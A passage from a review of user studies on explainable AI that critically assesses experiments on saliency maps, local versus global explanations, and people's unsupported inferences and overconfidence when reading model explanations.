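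Participants also complained that SHAP rescaled its bars for each case. When every feature had a small effect, the bars were still long, and some people took these features to be important. The same scaling problem makes two heatmaps hard to compare.

### Liking, trust and agreement with human attention

People may prefer one kind of map even if it doesn't help them predict anything better. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience of computer vision to rate gradient maps from networks trained in three ways. They saw maps for 20 images of clothing, animals and vehicles, without knowing which network each map came from. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. At the end, they chose the most comprehensible map from each set of three.

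| Training | Accuracy, clothing images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 80.5% | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, with smoothing | 80.3% | 80.8% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the maps from the smoothed network, and many said these were less noisy or matched the object better. But they trusted the most accurate network least. Someone worried about attacks might reasonably choose an adversarially trained network, but the students couldn't judge from the maps how well it resists attacks. The experiment shows that training can make maps more appealing, but it included no prediction task, so it didn't test whether training makes them more useful.

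Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people answers from a language model, some with words highlighted in the source text. Some of the highlighting came from attribution methods and some from other people. Participants found the human highlighting more helpful, but performance didn't differ significantly between the types of explanation. Participants who trusted the model more tended to perform worse. Highlighting from integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, but the people who saw it had the highest average performance.

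This is partly a result of the design. The model's answers were wrong half of the time, so suspicion helped, and with a more accurate model it might not. The study is better evidence that ratings are a poor substitute for measuring performance than that people should generally distrust explanations. An experiment by Lai and Tan, cited by Alqaraawi and colleagues, supports this reading, because highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the words were chosen at random.

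Whether saliency maps agree with human attention is another question. Schneider combined the tests of CLIP on artworks, described earlier, with an online survey of people trained in art history, to test whether the maps matched human judgements of what was relevant. Schneider concludes that the maps capture some aspects of human interpretation, but that this depends on how stable the concept is and how well CLIP represents it. The best method located 66 per cent of the large objects in one collection and 75 per cent in the other, but found few of the small ones. These figures are generous, because Schneider used whichever brightness threshold gave each method its best score.

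An art historian could use a saliency map to find a snake in a painting. But a map that closely matches a viewer's expectations doesn't show that the viewer can predict CLIP's score for another painting, and the match may even make errors harder to notice. Müller describes an experiment in which well-placed maps led people to agree with a classifier whether or not it was right.

### Why the benefits are small

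Unfaithful maps are probably part of the problem, since people can't learn about a classifier from a map that misrepresents it. In one experiment in Müller's review, Grad-CAM helped people recognise that a classifier relied on an artefact in its data, while people with integrated gradients did no better than chance. But making maps more faithful may not help much. People still made many mistakes with the oracle map, even though it contained the answer. Colin and colleagues also found that computed measures of fidelity didn't indicate which maps helped people. In another experiment, people who estimated ages from photographs did equally well with normal and distorted maps, although they may have ignored both.

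There is better evidence that many tasks don't suit saliency maps. Most of it comes from comparing experiments on different tasks, which also used different images, models and participants. Colin and colleagues provide more convincing evidence because they gave people the same instruction each time, and the maps still helped only when the location of the highlighting was informative. For example, a map that highlights a fox's face doesn't show what about the face led the classifier to choose the wrong species.

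The choice of examples may matter too, but researchers have hardly tested it. Alqaraawi and colleagues found only two earlier studies of how to choose which maps to show people. In their own experiment, they chose examples similar to each new photograph, and a quarter of these examples were misses, for which the heatmaps showed very little. The successful experiments on learning new categories combined maps with methods for selecting teaching images, so some of the benefit may have come from the selection.

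A more basic limit is that saliency maps are local. Most of these prediction tests require people to apply a map of one image to another image, which the map doesn't describe. This can work if the classifier uses the same cue consistently, such as snow in almost every picture of a wolf, because a few maps are then enough to reveal a rule that covers most of the pictures. But if the cues change from picture to picture, a few maps will miss most of them. That would explain why maps are better at revealing biases than at helping people predict outputs in general. It also supports a narrower version of the argument by Alqaraawi and colleagues, that single cases are insufficient only when the model's behaviour varies too much between them.

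But scope can't explain all of the weak results. Im and colleagues gave some people maps of the images they were judging, and these people still showed no clear improvement. With SmoothGrad, they chose the better model only 48.9 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

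## Experiments comparing local and global explanations

Most experiments with saliency maps gave people explanations of single cases only, so they can't show whether a description of the whole model would have helped more. Fewer experiments varied the scope of the explanation, either by giving people both kinds or by giving one group a local explanation and another group a wider one.

### Local and global explanations together

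Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, developed a method that produces local and global explanations of an image classifier from the same calculation. The method explains the classifier's output in terms of concepts, such as stripes or the colour red, instead of pixels. The user supplies some pictures that contain the concept and some that don't. At a chosen layer, the network represents each picture as a list of numbers, a. A linear classifier then finds the direction v in which the concept pictures differ from the others.

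TCAV, an earlier method, checks whether a small step along the concept vector v raises or lowers each image's score for a class. Its global score is the share of images whose class score rises. This ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that hardly matters can look important. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in pictures where the bars were red or green at random. Colour did not help with the task, and the network was 100 per cent accurate on test images, but TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the three layers.

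Their replacement applies integrated gradients along the concept's direction. In one version the calculation reduces to a subtraction:

effect of the concept = h(a) − h(a − λv)

where h is the class score and λ is how much of the concept to remove. This gives a local explanation of one image. The average over many images is the global explanation, so a reader can compare an image with what is typical of its class.

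In a user study, Schrouff and colleagues found that combining local and global explanations was more useful than giving a global explanation alone or no explanation. This supports adding local information, but the group with both kinds also had more information in total, and no group had local explanations alone.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, measured the separate effects of global and local explanations of agents that had learnt to play Pac-Man. The global explanation was a strategy summary, a set of short clips of the agent playing. The local explanation was a saliency map drawn over the clips. People who saw clips of important moments understood the agents significantly better than people who saw clips chosen at random. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that they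 helped people see what information an agent relied on.

### Local explanations compared with wider ones

The other experiments showed local and global explanations separately. In *Are you sure?*, Burkart, Robert and Huber asked 80 people to predict students' final grades, from 0 to 20, using facts such as study time and absences. After each prediction, participants received a computer's advice and could revise their answer. One group got advice from a linear regression and saw which features it relied on. The other three groups got advice from a random forest, one with no explanation, one with a local explanation and one with a global explanation.

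The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (second prediction − first prediction) / (advice − first prediction)

Someone who first predicts 10, receives the advice 14 and changes the prediction to 12 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

| Advice | Average error before | Average error after | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 6.48 | 5.12 | 0.59 |
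| Random forest, no explanation | 6.32 | 4.51 | 0.42 |
| Random forest, local explanation | 6.01 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Random forest, global explanation | 6.12 | 3.93 | 0.55 |

People gave the random forest's advice significantly more weight with either kind of explanation than without one. The difference in error between the local and global groups was not significant. Burkart and colleagues conclude that participants used local explanations more than global ones, but the two groups' weights of 0.56 and 0.55 don't support this. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

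People who use advice more don't necessarily make better judgements. The random forest's average error was 2.90, so participants would probably have done better by copying it. The group with the linear regression gave its advice the most weight, although the researchers had told participants that this model's average error was 4.64.

This experiment compared an explanation of the student in question with a "global" explanation made up of LIME explanations of three other students, whom submodular pick had chosen as representative. The similar results may mean that people responded more to having an explanation than to its content.

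In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined data from two of their earlier experiments, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 judged job candidates. Everyone saw an AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw how much each feature had contributed to the recommendation, while others saw a "model-centric" explanation.

When the AI was right, people with local explanations were more likely to decide correctly. The odds were 1.46 times as high, a difference that would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. High confidence mattered more, since it multiplied the odds by 2.83. The published coefficients imply the following rates of correct decisions:

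| AI's confidence | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

The AI's recommendation was right in all 1,066 of these decisions, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised the score. A fair test also needs cases where the AI was wrong, but Cau and Spano analysed only 133 such decisions, all with low confidence.

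In those decisions, the effect of scope depended on people's need for cognition, a measure of how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among people with a low need for cognition, 28 per cent copied the AI's mistake with a model-centric explanation and 11 per cent with a local one. Among people with a high need, the figures were 17 and 24 per cent. The evidence for this reversal is weak. It would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time, and the paper's table of coefficients implies much more copying in the hiring task, with figures of 81 and 62 per cent for people with a low need and 67 and 80 per cent for those with a high need. Both sets of figures show the same reversal, but they can't both describe the typical size of the effect.

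The model-centric explanation also differed in scope between the two tasks. It summarised the whole model in the hiring task, but in the loan task it was an Anchors rule, which covers only the cases that satisfy its conditions. The loan task therefore compared a local explanation with a regional one.

### Decision rules for heart disease

Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, came closest to comparing a local explanation with a complete one. They trained small decision trees to predict coronary heart disease and turned the branches into sentences. In their example, the local explanation is that Mr Bender has a high risk because his weight is not healthy and he drinks more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, even though he isn't a heavy smoker and his cholesterol isn't high. The global explanation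 consists of all four rules that lead to a high risk, followed by a statement that Mr Bender meets the fourth.

The 49 participants in the analysis each saw five patients: one with Shapley values, two with a local rule and two with a global list. For both the rules and the lists, one tree was simple and one was larger. Participants ticked the features they thought the model relied on, both before and after reading the explanation. The researchers counted each feature wrongly ticked or wrongly left out as an error.

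| Explanation | Agreed that it was complete | Share of features wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local rule, simple tree | 0.69 | 7% |
| Local rule, larger tree | 0.63 | 13% |
| Global list, simple tree | 0.68 | 19% |
| Global list, larger tree | 0.69 | 30% |

The ratings run from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". They didn't differ significantly between local and global explanations, but people made significantly more errors with the global ones.

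Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The right answer was the features in the rule for a local rule, but every feature in the tree for a global list. A participant who read Mr Bender's list and ticked only the features that explained his result would have left out HDL cholesterol, which appears in another rule, and lost a mark for a reasonable answer. The wording also caused errors. About half or more of the participants left out features that followed the words "even if", and many confused the different measures of cholesterol.

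Sivaprasad and colleagues report that most participants preferred global explanations. They base this on a program that sorted the participants into three groups by their ratings and scores. Sixteen people strongly preferred global explanations, 11 strongly preferred local ones, and the other 22 rated global explanations only slightly higher. Sorting people by their ratings will always produce groups whose ratings differ, so the safer conclusion is that preferences varied. Most participants were also much younger than the patients the model was for, since 82 per cent were aged 30 or under and the trees covered people of 60 and over.

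### Why findings on global explanations conflict

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found the same disagreement in a wider set of experiments. In some, global explanations helped people understand a model and kept them from trusting it too much, but in others they added work without improving performance.

Ziadeh and Knoche attribute this to the kind of data. When a model predicts something from a table, such as an offender's risk of committing another crime, people can't tell from the numbers whether the prediction is sensible, so it helps to know how the model generally uses each feature. When the data are texts or images, people can check the evidence themselves and need a general account less. The reader's expertise may also matter. According to the survey, experts in a field can often judge a single case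 from the raw data, so they care more about how the model works overall.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes from comparing a few experiments that also differed in their participants and designs. The survey cites two studies in which global explanations only added work, but its table lists one of them as using numerical and categorical data, not text or images. The experiments described above don't fit the pattern well either. Three of them used tabular data, and in those three the wider explanations did no better than the local ones.

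Two other differences probably explain as much. Testing a global explanation as an addition to a local one is different from testing it as a replacement. People deciding about one applicant need to know about that applicant, so a global explanation may be a useful addition but a poor substitute. Burkart and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which people given both local and global explanations did better than people given only the global one.

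Researchers also use the word "global" for very different things:

| Experiment | Local explanation | Wider explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Schrouff and colleagues | A concept's effect on one image | The average effect over many images |
| Huber, Weitz and colleagues | A saliency map for each moment of play | Clips of important moments |
| Burkart and colleagues | LIME for the student in question | LIME for three other students |
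| Cau and Spano, loans | Contributions of features | One rule that covers part of the input space |
| Cau and Spano, hiring | Contributions of features | A summary of the whole model |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues | The patient's own rule | Every high-risk rule, with the patient's marked |

Only the last of these wider explanations describes the model's decisions completely, because the model classifies any patient who meets none of the high-risk rules as low-risk. A finding that "global explanations" helped or failed is hard to interpret without knowing which of these explanations people saw.

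### What people infer beyond what they are shown

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers knew which questions an explanation could answer, which none of the experiments above did. Its 200 participants were in the United Kingdom, and most knew little or nothing about machine learning.

The lender example illustrates the mistake the experiments tested for. A slice that varies income and savings and fixes debt at 4 correctly shows that the lender approves applicant A, who has income 8 and savings 3, and would refuse A if savings were 2. The mistake is to conclude from this slice that income and savings are the most important features for A, because the slice doesn't show what would happen if debt changed.

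The models in the experiment predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from seven features, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Half of the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression and half saw explanations of a decision tree. Everyone saw four types:

- **A slice** showed how the prediction for one person changed as two features varied. A note explained that the other features stayed the same.
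- **A feature-importance chart** showed how much the model relied on each feature overall.
- **A counterfactual** gave the smallest change to two features that would reverse one person's prediction. For example, it might tell a high-risk person that the model would have predicted a low risk at a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29.
- **The model itself** appeared as a tree, or as an equation with a table of its weights.

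Each explanation came with a different disease and patient, so that people couldn't carry over what they had learnt from the last one. All the explanations matched the models exactly, so wrong answers came from how people read them.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The first was about something the explanation showed, and the second was about something it didn't show, so the correct answer to the second was always "cannot infer". For the slice, the second statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features in that person's result. For the feature-importance chart, it was that raising two of the features would increase the predicted risk. The chart showed only how important each feature was, not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk.

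| Explanation | Correct on what was shown | Correct on what was not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Slice | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39 per cent directly, and their regression coefficients imply the other three figures in the last column. Only the figure for the counterfactual is above the 33 per cent expected from choosing among the three answers at random.

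Scores were low partly because people were reluctant to answer "cannot infer". It was the right answer to four of each person's eight questions, but people chose it 1.9 times on average. Some may have assumed that a test question must have a definite answer. Others may have relied on what they already knew. Many people have heard that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, so they could have answered "true" without thinking that the chart showed it.

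The experiment provides less evidence about inferences from local to global and from global to local than Xuan and colleagues' description of it suggests. The statements about the slice and the counterfactual concerned "this person's result", so people who got them wrong had inferred too much about one case, not about the whole model. The experiment does test a kind of global over-reading with the feature-importance chart, because people inferred the direction of an effect from a chart of its size.

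### Whether easy explanations mislead more

Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to misread the explanations they understand best. Participants scored highest on questions about what was shown when they used the slice or the feature-importance chart, which they also rated easiest to understand. They scored significantly lower on questions about what was not shown with either of these than with the counterfactual.

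The comparison with the model doesn't support the conclusion that explanations mislead people more when they seem easier to understand. Participants rated the model as by far the hardest explanation to understand, so it should have misled them least. But the regression found that neither the slice nor the feature-importance chart was significantly worse than the model on what was not shown, and that the model was significantly worse than the counterfactual. The main difference is therefore that the counterfactual did better than the other three explanations.

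The types are also difficult to compare because the statements differed. It may be harder to notice that a bar chart has no plus or minus signs than that a sentence about two features leaves out the other five. It is also debatable whether the model itself left anything out. One statement was that blood pressure had the most impact on a person's result. A decision tree contains everything needed to calculate a feature's impact, but the answer depends on what "impact" means. In the lender example, savings ranked above income for applicant A by one measure and below it by another. Someone who answered "true" may have had a reasonable definition in mind.

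The best evidence for the conclusion comes from comparing the slice with the counterfactual. In the decision-tree version, both had the same statement about what was not shown, that BMI and glucose were the most influential of all seven features. Across both versions, people recognised that they couldn't tell about 24 per cent of the time with the slice and 39 per cent with the counterfactual, although the slice was much easier to read.

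Even this result could be partly due to confusion. A participant who doesn't understand an explanation may choose "cannot infer", which happens to be the right answer about missing information. The counterfactual confused many people, since only 53 per cent were right about what it showed. Xuan and colleagues checked whether unsure participants relied on this answer and found only a small difference, with low-confidence participants choosing it 1.95 times out of eight, against an average of 1.88. That check compared different participants, so it doesn't rule out that individual participants chose "cannot infer" more often for explanations that confused them.

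Participants' scores on what an explanation showed were not significantly related to their scores on what it left out. If understanding an explanation made people overlook its limits, those who understood it best should have been the worst at recognising what was missing. More educated participants did slightly better on both measures. The experiment therefore shows that people can still misread an explanation that is easy to read, but not that the ease causes the misreading.

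### Confidence and the illusion of explanatory depth

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On questions about what was shown, people who answered correctly were significantly more confident than people who didn't, for all four types. But on questions about what was not shown, people who made an unsupported inference were more confident overall than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

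The reversal was significant for the feature-importance chart and for the model itself, but not for the slice or the counterfactual. Overconfidence therefore doesn't depend on how easy an explanation is to read either, because it was clear for one easy explanation and for the hardest one. Some of the gap may also arise because people who are unsure are more likely to choose "cannot infer", so those who chose it would tend to report lower confidence even if everyone judged their own knowledge well.

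A related mistake is the illusion of explanatory depth, described by Rozenblit and Keil in 2002, in which people believe they understand something in far more depth than they do. *I think I get your point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether local explanations create this illusion in people without a technical background. Participants saw Shapley values for individual predictions and had to work out for themselves how the model behaved in general. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after the researchers tested it.

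This is more direct evidence of inference from local to global than the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, because participants built an account of the whole model from single cases. Someone who sees only applicant A's slopes, 3 for income and 8 for savings, could easily conclude that the lender cares most about savings, because nothing in A's chart shows that the order is reversed for applicant B. Ratings could also fall after a test because the questions were discouragingly hard, so the size of the fall isn't a precise measure of the illusion.

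The heart-disease experiment shows a sign of the same illusion, which the paper doesn't discuss. It measured understanding by how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the statement "Based on the explanation I understand how the model would behave for another patient". Local rules averaged 0.71 for the simple tree and 0.67 for the larger one, and global lists averaged 0.72 and 0.74. People felt almost as well prepared for another patient after reading one rule as after reading all of them, and the difference was not significant. But a local rule describes only patients who follow the same branch as the one on the page. Mr Bender's rule, for example, doesn't show that heavy smoking alone is enough for the model to predict a high risk.

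An explanation can also raise people's opinion of abilities it doesn't describe. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested this with a system that answers questions about pictures. The system sometimes received a black-and-white version of a picture that participants saw in colour, so it couldn't recognise colours reliably. People who saw explanations with the answers rated the system higher on every ability, whether or not it had the ability. The researchers had expected explanations to make the weakness with colour easier to notice. The explanations in this study were sentences rather than charts or heatmaps, so fluent writing may have contributed to the effect.

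### Remedies

The experiment by Xuan and colleagues suggests that the simplest remedy, a short note on what an explanation leaves out, isn't enough. Their slice came with a note that it held the other features constant, but roughly three-quarters of participants didn't recognise that the slice couldn't show which features mattered most. Every participant saw the note, so the experiment can't show whether more people would have made this mistake without it. A note that directly warned against the mistake might work better.

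Researchers have tested several other changes, though mostly for their effect on understanding or reliance and not on unsupported inferences:

| Change | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Several counterfactuals instead of one | Better understanding and higher satisfaction | Xuan and colleagues, citing Bove and others |
| Background information added to local feature importance | People felt they understood more | Xuan and colleagues, citing Bove and others |
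| Explanations that people can interact with | Better understanding | Xuan and colleagues, citing Cheng and others |
| Explanations only on request | No significant fall in copying of the AI's mistakes | Cau and Spano, citing their earlier work |
| People form their own view before seeing the AI's | More appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions | Ziadeh and Knoche, citing three studies |

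The last change has the best support, since it also helped in the experiments on flat prices. Feeling that one understands more is a doubtful benefit, because the illusion of explanatory depth inflates that feeling. The test by Chromik and colleagues suggests an easy alternative, which is to ask readers a few questions about new cases before they rely on an explanation. This may show them how much they don't know, although nobody has shown that they then make better decisions.

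Xuan and colleagues recommend pairing explanations so that each supplies information the other lacks, but they haven't tested this. They argue that nobody could list everything an explanation leaves out, and suggest showing a feature-importance chart beside a slice or a counterfactual so that readers don't have to guess which features matter.

The pairing could replace one mistake with another, because the chart is global and the mistake concerned one person's result. The lender's global chart has bars of 5 for income, 5 for savings and 4 for debt. A reader who saw it beside the slice for applicant A would learn that debt matters, but would probably conclude that it affects A's score less than income does. For A, an extra point of debt lowers the score by 4, while an extra point of income raises it by only 3. A's own chart, with bars of 3 for income, 8 for savings and 4 for debt, fits the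 slice, but the reader would need another chart for applicant B.
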